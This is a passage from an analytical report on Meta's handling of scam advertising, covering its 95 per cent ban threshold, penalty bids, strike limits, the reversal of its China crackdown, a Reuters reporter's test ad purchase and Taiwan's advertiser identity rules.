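Platforms sometimes leave up even obvious fakes. A video posted on Facebook in 2024, which got more than 600,000 views, seemed to show the retired Brazilian footballer Ronaldo Nazário recommending an online game called Plinko. The imitation of his voice didn't match his lips. The video promised that players could earn more than they would in ordinary Brazilian jobs such as teaching or driving a bus, but its link led to a different game.

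A user reported the video as a scam, but Meta didn't prioritize the report for human review, and the video stayed up. The user then appealed to the Oversight Board, a body that Meta created and funds to review its content decisions. Meta removed the video after the Board took up the case.

In June 2025 the Oversight Board ruled that Meta was wrong to leave the post up. It found that Meta already banned impersonating famous people to defraud others, but didn't let its ordinary reviewers enforce that ban. Only specialist teams could, and only in cases escalated to them. The Board thought Meta was probably letting through a significant amount of scam content as a result. It recommended letting ordinary reviewers enforce the ban and giving them a list of signs to look for, such as sound that doesn't match the picture or a mark left by an AI tool.

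Meta must follow the Board's rulings on individual posts but not its recommendations. Meta first responded that many of the Board's claims were "simply inaccurate" and pointed to its trial of face recognition. Face matching might have identified Ronaldo, but people in Brazil could easily recognize him without it, and someone still needed permission to remove the video.

The Board's list of signs will also become outdated quickly, because newer tools produce fewer errors in lip movements and voices. The promise that a phone game pays better than teaching would have been a longer-lasting sign.

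## Meta's 95 per cent ban threshold and its penalty prices

Fraud-detection software produces a score, and the platform must decide how high a score justifies turning an advertiser away. Meta's rules became public on 6 November 2025, when Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described the company's internal documents in an article that The Pulitzer Prizes later reprinted. Under these rules, Meta bans advertisers at a 95 per cent threshold and charges suspects below it higher prices, which it calls penalty bids.

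### What Meta earns from these ads

In late 2024 Meta projected that it would earn $16 billion that year, or 10.1 per cent of its revenue, from ads for scams and banned goods. This figure, the best known in the documents, includes ads for illegal casinos, sexual services and dubious medical products, so it overstates what Meta earned from scams.

The nearest figure for scams alone is the $7 billion a year that Meta attributed to "higher risk" scam ads. Meta estimated that it showed these ads 15 billion times a day. If both estimates are right, it earned about an eighth of a cent per showing.

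Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the 10.1 per cent estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" because it counted many legitimate ads. He said the true figure was lower but declined to give it. Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* includes a company statement that fraud accounted for less than 10 per cent of revenue. That would be true even if the leaked figures were correct, since $7 billion is about 4 per cent of Meta's 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. Indicator, a publication about digital deception, argues that even a lower figure means billions of dollars a year, and that platforms should have to give up this money to help victims or fund anti-scam groups.

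### What a 95 per cent threshold implies

A platform can make two mistakes. It can ban an honest advertiser, which does an amount of harm we can call W, or it can leave a scammer alone, which does harm L. Suppose the software says the probability of fraud is p. A ban then does an expected harm of (1 − p) × W, and leaving the advertiser alone does an expected harm of p × L. The ban is the better choice when

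p × L > (1 − p) × W

which is the same as

p > W ÷ (W + L)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the platform should ban anyone who is more likely than not to be a scammer. A threshold of 95 per cent makes sense only if W is 19 times L, because 19 ÷ (19 + 1) = 0.95.

If 100 advertisers each have an accurate score of 90 per cent, 90 are scammers and 10 are honest, and Meta bans none of them. This is the right decision if a wrongful ban is 19 times as bad as a missed scammer, because banning all 100 would do 190 units of harm and leaving them would do 90. But if a wrongful ban is only five times as bad, banning them would do 50 units of harm, so Meta's rule leads to the worse outcome.

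The call centres in the "Scam Empire" leak took about $9,000 from the average victim. If a scam account defrauds just one such person, the threshold is right only if a wrongful ban costs an honest business 19 times as much, or $171,000. Some firms would lose that much, but a typical small shop probably wouldn't.

L should include only the harm that a ban prevents, which is very little if the scammer can rent another account the next day. The honest shopkeeper probably doesn't know where to rent one. So weak identity checks make bans less useful, which makes a high threshold easier to defend.

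Reuters doesn't report how Meta chose 95 per cent, and Meta may never have written down a ratio of 19, but there are signs of how it weighed the two mistakes. In 2022 it classed scam ads as a "low severity" problem that made for a bad "user experience". The County of Santa Clara's *Complaint for Violations of the False Advertising Law* (2026), part of the Californian county's ongoing lawsuit against Meta over scam ads, cites a later Wall Street Journal report that Meta had put avoiding mistaken takedowns ahead of safety concerns.

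The trade publication PYMNTS objects that 95 per cent is far above the standard of evidence most regulators need in consumer protection cases. American civil courts usually require only that a claim be more likely true than not. The comparison isn't quite fair to Meta, because a court hears the accused before it decides, whereas software can ban a business instantly. The Stop Scams Caucus (2026), a bipartisan group in the House of Representatives, also criticised Meta's thresholds, writing to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that they had let criminal networks profit at Americans' expense.

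### The case for caution

A woman who makes children's clothes might find nearly all her customers through Instagram ads. If Meta wrongly bans her, her orders may stop that day, but she still has to pay her rent and loans. She may not be able to find out why the software flagged her. Meta has so many advertisers that such mistakes would add up quickly. If a million advertisers were accurately scored as 90 per cent likely to be scammers, banning them all would shut out about 100,000 honest ones.

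The mistakes would also fall unevenly. A real financial adviser uses many of the same words as a fake one, and a genuine clearance sale looks like a fake shop. New businesses are at particular risk. Meta found in 2022 that 70 per cent of newly active advertisers were promoting scams, illicit goods or "low quality" products, so being new is a reasonable warning sign for its software to use. With a low threshold, Meta might ban honest newcomers largely because they are new.

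This is a strong argument against banning people on weak evidence, but a platform can instead hold a suspect's ads for a day, ask for identity documents or have a person look at the landing page. Suppose such a check harms an honest firm a hundredth as much as a ban would, and stops a scammer just as well. With Meta's implied ratio, W falls from 19 times L to 0.19 times L, and the threshold for the check falls to 0.19 ÷ 1.19, or about 16 per cent. No real check would stop every scammer, so the right threshold is higher than 16 per cent. Still, a 95 per cent threshold for bans is consistent with investigating advertisers at a far lower score.

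### How penalty bids work

Meta's documents from the summer of 2024 called penalty bids a centrepiece of its efforts against scams.

In a second-price auction, a simple kind of ad auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the next-highest bid. Suppose a suspected scammer bids $10 and two honest shops bid $7 and $5. The suspected scammer wins and pays $7. Real prices for a single showing are far lower.

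Meta could penalise the suspect by multiplying its bid by a weight below 1. With a weight of 0.8, the $10 bid counts as $8, which still beats the honest shop's $7. The suspect then pays the smallest bid that would still have won, $7 ÷ 0.8 = $8.75. With a weight of 0.6, the bid counts as $6, so the honest shop wins.

| Treatment of the suspect | Its $10 bid counts as | Winner | Meta receives |
|---|---|---|---|
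| No penalty | $10 | Suspect | $7.00 |
| Weight of 0.8 | $8 | Suspect | $8.75 |
| Weight of 0.71 | $7.10 | Suspect | $9.86 |
| Weight of 0.6 | $6 | Honest shop | $6.00 |
| Ban | – | Honest shop | $5.00 |

A mild penalty earns Meta more money but doesn't protect the user, who still sees the scam ad. Meta would earn the most from the largest penalty that still let the suspected advertiser win the auction. A heavier penalty protects the user by making the suspect lose, but it costs Meta a dollar.

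A consumer group that sued Meta in 2026 wrote in its complaint, "The riskier the advertiser, the more money Meta makes," according to KTVU's *Meta scam ad lawsuit alleges company profited billions while misleading users*. In the example, this is true only until the weight drops below 0.7, when Meta starts to lose money.

Honest advertisers can pay more even when the penalty works. With a weight of 0.6, the winning shop pays $6, but it would have paid $5 if Meta had banned the suspect. The County of Santa Clara complains that scammers push up the price of legitimate ads in the real auction.

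In the real auction, Meta adds a "quality" value to each bid, based partly on how relevant the ad is to its audience. In the county's example, a $2 bid with a quality value of $2 beats a $3 bid with a quality value of $0.50. The county argues that Meta is at fault whatever value it gives a scam ad, because a high value helps the scammer win and a low value means that Meta recognises a bad ad and sells the space anyway. The argument about low values is weaker, because a low value also makes the scam ad more likely to lose.

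### Did the penalties work?

Stone said that tests in the months after Meta introduced penalty bids showed a fall in scam reports and a slight fall in overall advertising revenue. Some suspects probably lost auctions or stopped bidding, because revenue should have risen if they had paid the higher prices and kept winning.

The drop in reports is harder to interpret. Platformer questions how meaningful a decline is when Meta's own staff had found that the company mishandled most valid reports, and users may give up reporting if nothing happens. Stone also gave no figures for either drop. The tests, as he described them, compared penalties with no penalties, so they don't show how many more people Meta would have protected by rejecting the ads.

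Whether to reject an advertiser must depend on its score, because rejecting everyone at 60 per cent would hurt many honest firms, while rejecting everyone at 94 per cent would hurt few. But Meta also used penalty prices when little doubt remained. In 2024 it found that more than half the ads of one customer, Beijing Tengze Technology, broke Meta's rules on deceptive practices. Beijing Tengze was among Meta's 200 largest advertisers, along with BMW and American Express. Meta charged the company more but kept selling it ads. Meta told Reuters that it later cut ties with Beijing Tengze but didn't say when. The address the company had given as its headquarters did not exist.

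A higher price also has the least effect on the scammers who earn the most. By the estimate given earlier, the people behind the 321 British Quantum AI ads needed 20 to 40 depositors to cover their advertising costs. If Meta had charged them a quarter more, as in the example with a weight of 0.8, they would have needed 25 to 50, which might not have deterred them. The same increase could ruin an honest shop that makes a small profit on each sale, so some of the advertisers whom penalties drive away may be ones Meta wrongly suspected.

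### Eight strikes, 32 strikes, 500 strikes

Meta's limit of eight flags for financial fraud applied to small advertisers. Some "High Value Accounts" could collect more than 500 strikes and stay open. EMARKETER's *Meta tightens its protocols to address scam ads* cites a 2024 document, seen by The Wall Street Journal, that allowed up to 32 strikes for financial fraud before a ban. The limits may have applied to different kinds of account, but Meta hasn't publicly explained why they differ.

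Even eight strikes could be lenient. Suppose one advertiser in ten is a scammer, and a scammer is five times as likely as an honest advertiser to receive each strike. One strike raises the probability of fraud from 10 per cent to 36 per cent. A second raises it to 74 per cent, a third to 93 per cent, and a fourth to about 99 per cent. With these invented numbers, an advertiser would exceed Meta's own 95 per cent threshold on its fourth strike.

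The calculation assumes that each strike is independent evidence, but often it isn't. Software that misreads an honest ad will probably misread 20 copies of it, so the 20 strikes would be little more evidence than one. Large advertisers also run more ads, so they collect more mistaken strikes. For a retailer with a million ads, 500 strikes would be one for every 2,000 ads. Meta could allow for this by limiting the share of an advertiser's ads that break the rules. But the name "High Value Accounts" suggests that Meta based the extra leniency on spending, and scammers can also spend a lot.

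The published limits don't explain every case. Meta removed at least 45 of the 59 identical ads from Senior Health Daily USA, the page with the fake Medicare card, but still let the page upload more. Either Meta counted many removals as one strike, or it recorded them against ad accounts rather than the page, or it gave this customer an unusually high limit.

Meta staff noticed that obvious offenders were staying on its platforms. In 2025 one employee began a weekly report, praised by colleagues, on the "Scammiest Scammer", the advertiser with the most user complaints about scams that week. Reuters checked five accounts from one of the reports and found two still live more than six months after it was written. Meta took those two down after Reuters asked about them.

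### The limit on lost revenue

According to a February 2025 document, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take action that would cost Meta more than 0.15 per cent of its revenue in the first half of that year. Meta took in $90 billion in that period, so the limit was about $135 million. "We have specific revenue guardrails," the team's manager wrote. Stone said that the figure came from a revenue projection and wasn't a hard limit.

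If higher-risk scam ads brought in $7 billion a year, $135 million is about 4 per cent of the $3.5 billion they brought in over six months. But the team could probably have removed more than 4 per cent of the scam ads, because Meta can sell the empty space to someone else. In the invented auction, banning the suspect cost Meta $2, although the suspect had been paying $7. If that ratio held generally, a loss of $135 million would cover removing about $470 million worth of scam ads.

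Meta's removal of the four fraudulent campaigns in 2025 gives Stone's denial some support. They had been bringing in $67 million a month, or about $400 million over half a year. Losing that revenue might have reached or exceeded the limit unless other advertisers took over most of the space. If Meta had treated the limit as absolute, it would have had to consider carefully whether to remove them.

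The allowance covered both scams and honest ads that the team blocked by mistake. Each mistake left less of the allowance for removing real scams, which gave the team a good reason to make its software more accurate. The allowance also made large scammers more expensive to ban than small ones.

Lost revenue changes the meaning of the 95 per cent threshold as well. Call the income that Meta loses by banning an advertiser R. Meta loses R whether the advertiser is guilty or not, so from the company's point of view a ban is worthwhile when

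p > (W + R) ÷ (W + L)

Suppose Meta thought a wrongful ban was only four times as bad as a missed scammer. If it ignored revenue, it would ban at 80 per cent. If it also counted lost income worth three quarters of L, the threshold would be 4.75 ÷ 5, which is again 95 per cent. An outsider who sees only the threshold can't tell whether Meta cares a great deal about honest firms, or cares moderately about them and also about its income.

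The County of Santa Clara goes further, alleging that Meta can raise the threshold to smooth its earnings or reach a revenue target. It makes this claim "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a plaintiff believes but hasn't yet shown. Much of the rest of the complaint relies on Reuters, so it isn't independent confirmation of the leaked figures.

### Targets that allow for growth

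After executives presented Zuckerberg with what they called a moderate plan in October 2024, Meta set targets for reducing its income from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods. The share of revenue was to fall from 10.1 per cent in 2024 to 7.3 per cent by the end of 2025, 6 per cent by the end of 2026 and 5.8 per cent in 2027. The plan concentrated on countries where Meta feared that regulators would act soon. (Stone disputed the claim in the documents that Meta would act only when forced to.)

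The county objects that Meta could meet such targets just by earning more from everyone else. Meta's revenue grew by 22 per cent in 2025, to about $201 billion. To test the objection, the table applies each target to a full year and assumes the same growth in 2026 and 2027.

| Year | Share from scams and banned goods | Meta's revenue | Income this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 10.1% (Meta's estimate) | $164.5 billion | $16.6 billion |
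| 2025 | 7.3% (target) | $201 billion | $14.7 billion |
| 2026 | 6% (target) | $245 billion (assumed) | $14.7 billion |
| 2027 | 5.8% (target) | $299 billion (assumed) | $17.4 billion |

At that rate of growth, Meta could meet every target and still earn more from these ads in 2027 than in 2024. Slower growth would lower the 2027 figure.

It is reasonable to measure scams as a percentage of the ads people see, because this shows how likely each ad is to be a scam. But scam ads' share of revenue is a poor substitute for that percentage, because it also depends on what Meta charges for them. If Meta doubled the price of scam ads, their share of revenue could rise even if users saw fewer of them. A price cut might likewise lower the share without reducing the number of scam ads users saw.

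### More scams for people who click

Meta had about 3.56 billion daily users in early 2026, so 15 billion higher-risk scam ads a day would average about four per person. The ads aren't spread evenly, because Meta's system tends to show more of them to people who click on one, as the company acknowledges in its documents.

The problem is older than AI-made endorsements. *The Patterns of Digital Deception* (2024) quotes a 2018 Bloomberg investigation that explained how it worked for sellers of dubious pills. Scammers used to guess which fake endorsement would appeal to which group. Facebook then began doing this for them by tracking who clicked and who bought, and showing the ad to others who seemed likely to buy. Honest advertisers get the same service, but when the ad is a scam, it reaches the people most likely to lose money.

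This can also defeat a penalty bid. If Meta applies the heavier weight of 0.6 to the suspect who bids $10 against a shop's $7, the bid counts as $6 and the suspect loses the auction for an average user. But the suspect may be willing to bid $20 to reach a user who has already clicked on several investment scams and so most needs protection. That bid counts as $12, so the suspect beats the shop and pays $11.67.

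The Rhode Island Attorney General's Office alleges that Meta knowingly used personal data to help advertisers reach vulnerable people (*Attorney General Neronha sues Meta for fraudulent advertisements*, 2026). Reuters' reporting shows that Meta knew its system was sending more scams to people who clicked on them, but not that anyone designed the system to seek out gullible people. Meta has called the lawsuit "unfounded" (Horwitz and Paul, *Rhode Island Sues Meta Over Alleged Tolerance for Scam Advertising*, 2026).

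Meta could use the same records to help users, since it knows who clicked on an ad that it later removed as a scam. Indicator reports that Rob Leathern, a former Facebook manager who worked on ad safety, has suggested notifying those users. Investment scams often take weeks, so a warning could reach someone who had paid the first €250 but not the next €10,000. Meta could also stop counting clicks on removed scam ads as a sign of interest.

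### Rules since the leak, and at other companies

Meta doesn't appear to have announced any change to the ban threshold, the strike limits or the penalty bids since the documents leaked. The main change it has announced is to verify the identity of more advertisers. According to Meta's *Fighting Scammers and Protecting People With New Technology and Partnerships* (2026), verified advertisers should bring in 90 per cent of its advertising revenue by the end of 2026, up from 70 per cent in March that year. The company says verification will cover the riskiest categories, and the remaining 10 per cent will come from low-risk businesses such as a local ice cream shop.

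Meta's advertising revenue in 2025 was more than $196 billion, so the remaining tenth would be nearly $20 billion, more than the company had projected from all scams and banned goods in 2024. Much therefore depends on how well Meta can tell which businesses are low-risk. PPC Land's *Meta deploys AI and law enforcement to fight scams across Facebook WhatsApp* points out that Meta also hasn't disclosed how it will verify the others. In December 2026, weeks before the deadline, the European Commission's preliminary view was still that Meta had done too little to limit scam ads, according to *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (Markovic, 2026).

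Google began moving towards verifying every advertiser in 2020 and said in 2025 that it had verified more than 90 per cent of them. That figure isn't comparable with Meta's target, which is a percentage of revenue. Google also reported permanently suspending 700,000 advertisers for impersonating public figures, according to Platformer. Since 2021 it has had a public strike system for certain violations, which starts with a warning and leads to account suspension at the third strike. Little is known about TikTok's enforcement beyond the view of consultants who studied the Chinese advertising market for Meta and called TikTok "stricter". Neither Google nor TikTok seems to have published the probability of fraud at which it bans an advertiser. Meta's threshold is known only because someone leaked it, and its rivals' thresholds could be higher or lower.

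Verification could also give Meta reason to ban advertisers at a lower probability of fraud, because each ban would prevent more harm if banned scammers found it hard to get another verified identity.

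## Meta's 2024 crackdown on Chinese ad agencies and its reversal

In the second half of 2024, Meta cut the share of its Chinese advertising revenue that came from banned ads from 19 per cent to 9 per cent. It then disbanded the team responsible for the reduction, and by mid-2025 the share was back at about 16 per cent. Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters found these figures in internal Meta documents and published them on 15 December 2025.

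The percentages cover illegal gambling, pornography and other banned content as well as scams. Reuters gives no separate figure for scams.

### How Chinese ads reach Facebook

China's government blocks Facebook and Instagram at home but lets Chinese companies advertise on them to people abroad. Meta's revenue from China rose from $7.4 billion in 2022 to $18.4 billion in 2024, or 11 per cent of its total revenue. Meta staff believed that about a quarter of all ads for scams and banned products on its platforms came from China.

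Meta's staff didn't regard its two biggest Chinese customers, the online retailers Shein and Temu, as a source of fraud. Together they spent an average of $17 million a day, according to documents from July 2024. At that rate they would account for about $6.2 billion of the year's revenue. Banned ads made up 19 per cent of all Chinese advertisers' spending, so if none came from Shein or Temu, they made up about 29 per cent of what the other advertisers spent.

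Meta sells most of its ads in China through 11 large agencies, which it calls top-tier resellers. It pays them a commission of roughly 10 per cent to recruit advertisers and run their ads from agency accounts. The resellers can share these accounts with smaller, second-tier agencies, which find advertisers of their own. Meta may therefore have no dealings with the business behind an ad.

An advertiser can be hard to find. The majority owner of Beijing Tengze, the top-200 advertiser whose headquarters didn't exist, also controlled other companies that advertised on Facebook. Reuters visited one company's registered office in Shenzhen and found an empty room with rubbish on the floor. The company had missed rent payments and left in spring 2024. Some months later it was recruiting social media advertisers, preferably with experience selling "small black goods" (slang for black-market products)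 in Europe and America.

### What a delay is worth

When Meta's software flags an ad from an ordinary account, it often shuts the ad down immediately, but a flagged ad from a top-tier agency's account keeps running until a person reviews it. That can take days if the reviewers are busy, and sometimes it never happens. Meta calls this protection "mistake prevention". Yinolink, one of its Chinese partners, promised customers an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents".

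The privilege protects honest clients from the software's mistakes, but the delay may also give scammers all the time they need. If the software flags an ad one hour after it starts, the ad runs for one hour on an ordinary account but 73 hours on a protected account with a three-day queue. An advertiser spending $21,000 a day, as Senior Health Daily USA did, would buy about $64,000 worth of ads in 73 hours, compared with less than $1,000 in one hour.

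Many campaigns need less than three days. ESET found that scammers had shortened theirs to a few hours, so the operator may have collected the phone numbers and stopped paying for the ad by the time a reviewer opens it. One member of Meta's staff wrote that the extra time was "adequate for scammers to accomplish their objectives".

Meta could keep human review but take flagged ads offline until a reviewer checks them, though slow reviews would then keep honest clients' flagged ads offline too.

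### The crackdown and its end

Meta had already stopped verifying new Chinese agencies in 2023 because of the "high harm" they were causing. In April 2024, staff warned the leaders of its safety operations that the harm was growing, and Meta set up a team to deal with China. Reuters reports only that the team used various tougher enforcement tools, so outsiders can't tell which ones worked.

Meta also hired Propellerfish, a London consultancy, to find out why its Chinese business produced so many banned ads. An "ad optimization specialist" told a consultant posing as a customer that breaking or following the rules "doesn't make much difference for us". Propellerfish described an industry of such specialists, who exploit weaknesses in Meta's enforcement and often pay for the ads with informal loans, including from loan sharks. It found that fake and stolen user accounts were widespread and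 that buying an ad account was "trivially easy". Scammers also used AI to forge documents in case Meta asked for verification. The Chinese authorities generally did not intervene because the victims lived abroad.

The consultants warned Meta that its "own behaviour and policies" were encouraging corruption in the Chinese ad market, and found the company more tolerant than its main competitors. That comparison seems to rest on the impressions of people in the industry rather than on counts of ads, but scammers act on such impressions when they decide where to advertise.

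Meta then reversed the crackdown. According to a document from late 2024, the China team was "asked to pause" its work after an "Integrity Strategy pivot and follow-up from Zuck". Meta disbanded the team, shelved other measures that had done well in internal tests, and resumed verifying new agencies to "unlock" revenue. In February 2025 managers gave up the goal of bringing Chinese ads into line with those from the rest of the world and aimed instead to "maintain the % of global harm" from China.

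Andy Stone, Meta's spokesman, gave a different account. He said that the team was always meant to be temporary, that Zuckerberg hadn't ordered it disbanded, and that Zuckerberg's instruction was to "redouble efforts" against scams everywhere, including in China. Stone said Meta dropped the goal for China as part of concentrating on the most dangerous harms worldwide. He also said that over 18 months Meta had blocked or removed 46 million ads from its Chinese partners, usually before anyone saw them.

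Lazarus (2025), in *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*, adds that Meta itself detected more than 99 per cent of the reseller accounts found to be breaking its fraud rules. That percentage excludes accounts that nobody found. Moving people from China to a worldwide effort could have been sensible, but the rise in the share from 9 to 16 per cent is hard to reconcile with redoubled efforts in China.

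### What the three percentages can show

Meta applied the crackdown to its whole Chinese business, so there is no control group, such as similar agencies it left alone. We therefore can't be sure what would have happened without the crackdown.

The share might have fallen even without the crackdown. Companies set up special teams when a problem is unusually bad, and such problems often get better anyway. Meta's staff had also noticed that scams decline worldwide during China's Golden Week holiday in October, which fell within the crackdown, though a week's holiday can't explain much of a six-month change. Or honest companies might have spent more before Christmas, making banned ads a smaller part of the total. For that alone to bring the share down from 19 to 9 per cent, Meta's Chinese revenue would have had to more than double, which had previously taken about two years.

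The rebound is much stronger evidence that the crackdown worked than the fall alone. The fall could have been a natural dip, but it would be quite a coincidence for that dip to end just after the team was disbanded. A loss of honest advertisers can't easily explain the rise either. Even if Shein and Temu had both stopped advertising, the share would have risen only from 9 per cent to about 14 per cent, short of the actual 16.

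Enforcement probably reduced banned ads, and stopping it probably brought them back. It is much harder to tell which part of the enforcement mattered, because Meta changed several things at about the same time and had also begun charging suspected scammers more in 2024.

The new agencies seem to have had only a small direct effect. Lazarus reports that Meta let back in 4,000 second-tier agencies, worth $240 million a year in advertising, and that about half of that advertising broke the rules. That is about $120 million a year in banned ads, whereas a rise of seven percentage points on $18.4 billion is about $1.3 billion. Unless the new agencies grew very quickly, more than nine tenths of the rebound came from elsewhere, most likely from agencies Meta was already working with. Stone said Meta stopped verifying new agencies again in late 2024 because of their high rates of misconduct.

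The crackdown may have protected users less than the percentages suggest, because scammers could have moved to accounts outside China, which these figures don't cover. It also didn't make Chinese ads unusually clean. By Meta's own rough estimates for 2024, banned ads brought in about 9 per cent of its revenue outside China, so the team had brought Chinese advertisers down to what was normal elsewhere. (Reuters applies the 19 per cent to the whole of 2024, which looks too high for a year in which the share halved, but a lower figure hardly changes this result.)

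Six months is also a short time. Scammers hadn't found a way around the team by the end of 2024, but they might have found one by the end of 2025.

### 800 accounts

In early 2025 Meta began cutting the commissions of agencies that brought in too many scams or false advertisers. That May, during a spike in violations, its staff examined a sample of Chinese ads and found 800 accounts that had run $28 million worth of banned ads in the previous month. More than 75 per cent of that spending came from accounts with the partner protections.

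One employee asked whether Meta would punish the agencies that controlled these accounts. A colleague said no, because "the revenue impact is too high". The enforcement team proposed closing only a small group of accounts that human reviewers had found ran almost only banned ads. The accounts' banned ads brought in $2.8 million a month, and the team still wanted to check that colleagues responsible for growth wouldn't object.

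If Meta's Chinese revenue stayed at its 2024 level, a 16 per cent share comes to about $245 million a month. The proposal would have removed roughly 1 per cent of that, and staff didn't expect even that loss to last. They concluded that "it's likely the revenue will return" because advertisers could switch to accounts that were still open. Stone said that the numbers in the document weren't final and that Meta had removed many dozens of accounts.

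The agencies had little reason to turn such customers away. At a 10 per cent commission, the protected part of that $28 million would have earned them about $2 million in a month, minus whatever Meta deducted for bad ads. Reuters doesn't say how large the deductions were.

Rob Leathern, the former Facebook manager, suggested to Lazarus that Meta could impose a stronger penalty by measuring how many banned ads come from each partner and dropping the worst ones. This might work better than closing accounts, because a scammer can easily find another account, but there are only 11 top agencies. The remaining agencies would have good reason to check their clients, whom they or their sub-agencies deal with directly. But each top agency probably brings Meta around a billion dollars a year. If Meta dropped one, many of its honest clients would presumably move to another agency, so Meta would lose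 much less than that, but still more than the growth team would probably have accepted in May 2025.

### A reporter buys some ads

In November 2025 Horwitz tested the system. He built a flimsy website for an invented business, "Jeff Horwitz Research", and wrote an ad asking whether people wanted to earn 10 per cent a week, which would turn $100 into more than $14,000 if compounded for a year. He used his real name and told the agencies that he wanted to run banned ads.

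Two of the agencies, Bluefocus Agency in Vietnam and Green Orange in Hong Kong, were official Meta partners, whom Meta's directory described as "trusted experts". The third, an Estonian firm called Uproas, wasn't in the directory. All three asked whether he intended to follow Meta's rules. When he said he didn't, they charged him a slightly higher commission.

Each account cost $30 or less to set up, payable in cryptocurrency, and was ready within hours. The Bluefocus account belonged to GatherOne and the Uproas account to a unit of Cheetah Mobile, both leading Chinese partners of Meta. Bluefocus told Reuters that it doesn't run banned ads. A day later, someone using Bluefocus's official WhatsApp account offered Horwitz $500 to help create fake American accounts.

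Before Horwitz published the ads, Meta offered to improve them with its Advantage+ tool, which produced ten versions with new text and new pictures, including AI-generated people of different ethnicities. His own ad had contained only a question, but one of the new versions read "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" and promised "a steady weekly income with our proven system". Meta suggested that he approve all ten and let its software spend his money on whichever did best. Horwitz refused, partly because Reuters forbids its reporters to make false statements.

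The tool is presumably designed to make any ad more attractive, whatever the ad sells. In its lawsuit, the County of Santa Clara points out that Meta warns users in its terms that its AI tools may produce "misleading" material. For a scammer, the tool does the copywriting and testing that an affiliate would otherwise do.

Meta's systems began approving Horwitz's ads within 20 minutes. The ads ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. In the first four days, they brought him well over 100 clicks and more than three dozen inquiries, one from a man in North Carolina who had been "up all night looking for work". Horwitz told everyone who wrote to him that he was a reporter and that the returns were too good to be true.

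Even if he spent all of the roughly $300 he had planned to, each inquiry cost him about $8. The call centres in the "Scam Empire" leak in effect paid affiliates around $70 for each completed form. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because ads in India and Brazil are cheap and an inquiry isn't the same as a completed form. Still, Meta could probably have charged several times as much before such ads stopped being profitable.

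Horwitz sought out willing agencies, so his test doesn't measure how many would have refused. It also doesn't prove that the partner protections kept the ads running, since Meta's software may never have flagged them. But in an earlier test he ran without an agency, Meta's systems shut down flagged ads immediately.

### The partner programme in 2026

Meta said its Chinese partners aren't allowed to work with foreign agencies and that it would investigate. Meta deleted the partner directory and put the programme under review shortly before the article appeared. In February 2026, it said it was also working on better vetting.

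The programme was still running in May, according to the County of Santa Clara, which had found more partners making similar offers. Digital Pyramid had advertised "Whitelisted ad accounts" in Meta's own directory, and on its website Orange Trail promised advertising "Without Bans". To earn a badge in one category, a partner had to show at least $2 million of ad spending in 180 days, a requirement that does not test honesty. Wagner (2026) reports that Meta will fight the lawsuit.

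*Updating Our Transparency Requirements for Ad-Buying Solutions* (Medina, 2026) announced that companies using Meta's ad-buying tools are not allowed to combine several advertisers in one ad account. This new rule could help a little, because it should make it easier to close one client's account without hurting the others. However, Meta can approve exceptions in writing, and a separate account doesn't reveal who is behind it. Meta doesn't appear to have announced an end to the protection for flagged agency ads.

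GatherOne, whose account Horwitz had rented, won four awards at a Meta summit for agencies in January 2026, the month after Reuters named it. The Tech Transparency Project's *Meta’s Chinese Partner Behind Deluge of Nudify Ads*, published that July, traced 30,800 ads for face-swapping and other AI apps to 210 Facebook pages that named GatherOne as the advertiser. More than 7,600 of the ads promoted apps that could make fake nude or sexual images of women. These ads broke Meta's rules but were not scams, so they are relevant here only for how Meta treated a partner after a public warning. Meta had removed ads from 179 of the pages, but at least two dozen of those pages continued to run ads.

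TTP could find the ads because EU law requires platforms to disclose who is behind an ad and who paid for it. But the disclosures named the agency in both places, so the public couldn't see who the client was.

GatherOne responded by suspending new account applications for apps of this kind. In September the Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Ran Hundreds of Paid Ads with Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* (2026) again traced illegal ads to Meta's Chinese partners, including a state-controlled company. Meta hasn't published the share of its Chinese revenue that comes from banned ads, and the leaked figures stop in mid-2025, so nobody outside the company knows whether the changes since then have reduced that share.

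## Taiwan's identity checks for advertisers

Since 1 January 2025, Facebook, Google, TikTok and the messaging app LINE have had to verify the identity of everyone who advertises to people in Taiwan. Few other places required this, and Meta was working to prevent more from doing so, according to internal documents that Jeff Horwitz of Reuters described on 31 December 2025 in an article reprinted by The Pulitzer Prizes. Taiwan's government and Meta both measured the change in scam ads and got very different results.

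### From financial ads to all ads

Scammers in Taiwan were using the names of people such as Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA, to promote fake investments, and in 2023 the government first ordered platforms to verify anyone who advertised financial products. Taipei Times' *Platforms have 24 hours to remove fraudulent posts* reports that police planned to enforce the new law by fining a platform NT$120,000, or less than US$4,000, if it left a fraudulent ad up for more than a day after a police notice.

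Taiwan's National Police Agency (2024) reported that police asked Meta to take down 46,517 investment scam ads in the second quarter of 2024, and that similar ads kept appearing after the removals. Regulators had agreed to Meta's request for more time to comply with the 2023 law, but they weren't satisfied with what Meta did in the following months.

In July 2024 Taiwan passed the Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act, which requires large platforms to verify every advertiser and whoever pays for the ad. A platform that fails can be fined between NT$200,000 and NT$5 million, or up to NT$25 million in serious cases, according to the Presidential Office Gazette. Meta staff wrote that regulators had told them to expect a fine of US$180,000 for every unverified scam ad, which is close to the NT$5 million maximum for ordinary cases.

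At that rate, the ads that police reported in one quarter of 2024 would have cost Meta $8.4 billion in fines if they had all come from unverified advertisers. Meta estimated that 18 per cent of its advertising in Taiwan, worth $342 million a year, broke its rules on false advertising or banned products, which implies total annual advertising revenue there of about $1.9 billion. Fines for fewer than a quarter of the reported ads would have equalled that revenue. Meta's staff did a similar calculation and concluded that the fines would exceed the company's total profits in Taiwan, which would make leaving the market cheaper than disobeying. Meta hurried to verify its advertisers before the deadline.

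The police fine had applied only to ads that stayed up after a warning, so Meta could avoid it by quickly removing the ads it was warned about. Under the new law, Meta was liable as soon as it ran an unverified advertiser's ad.

### What Meta has actually paid

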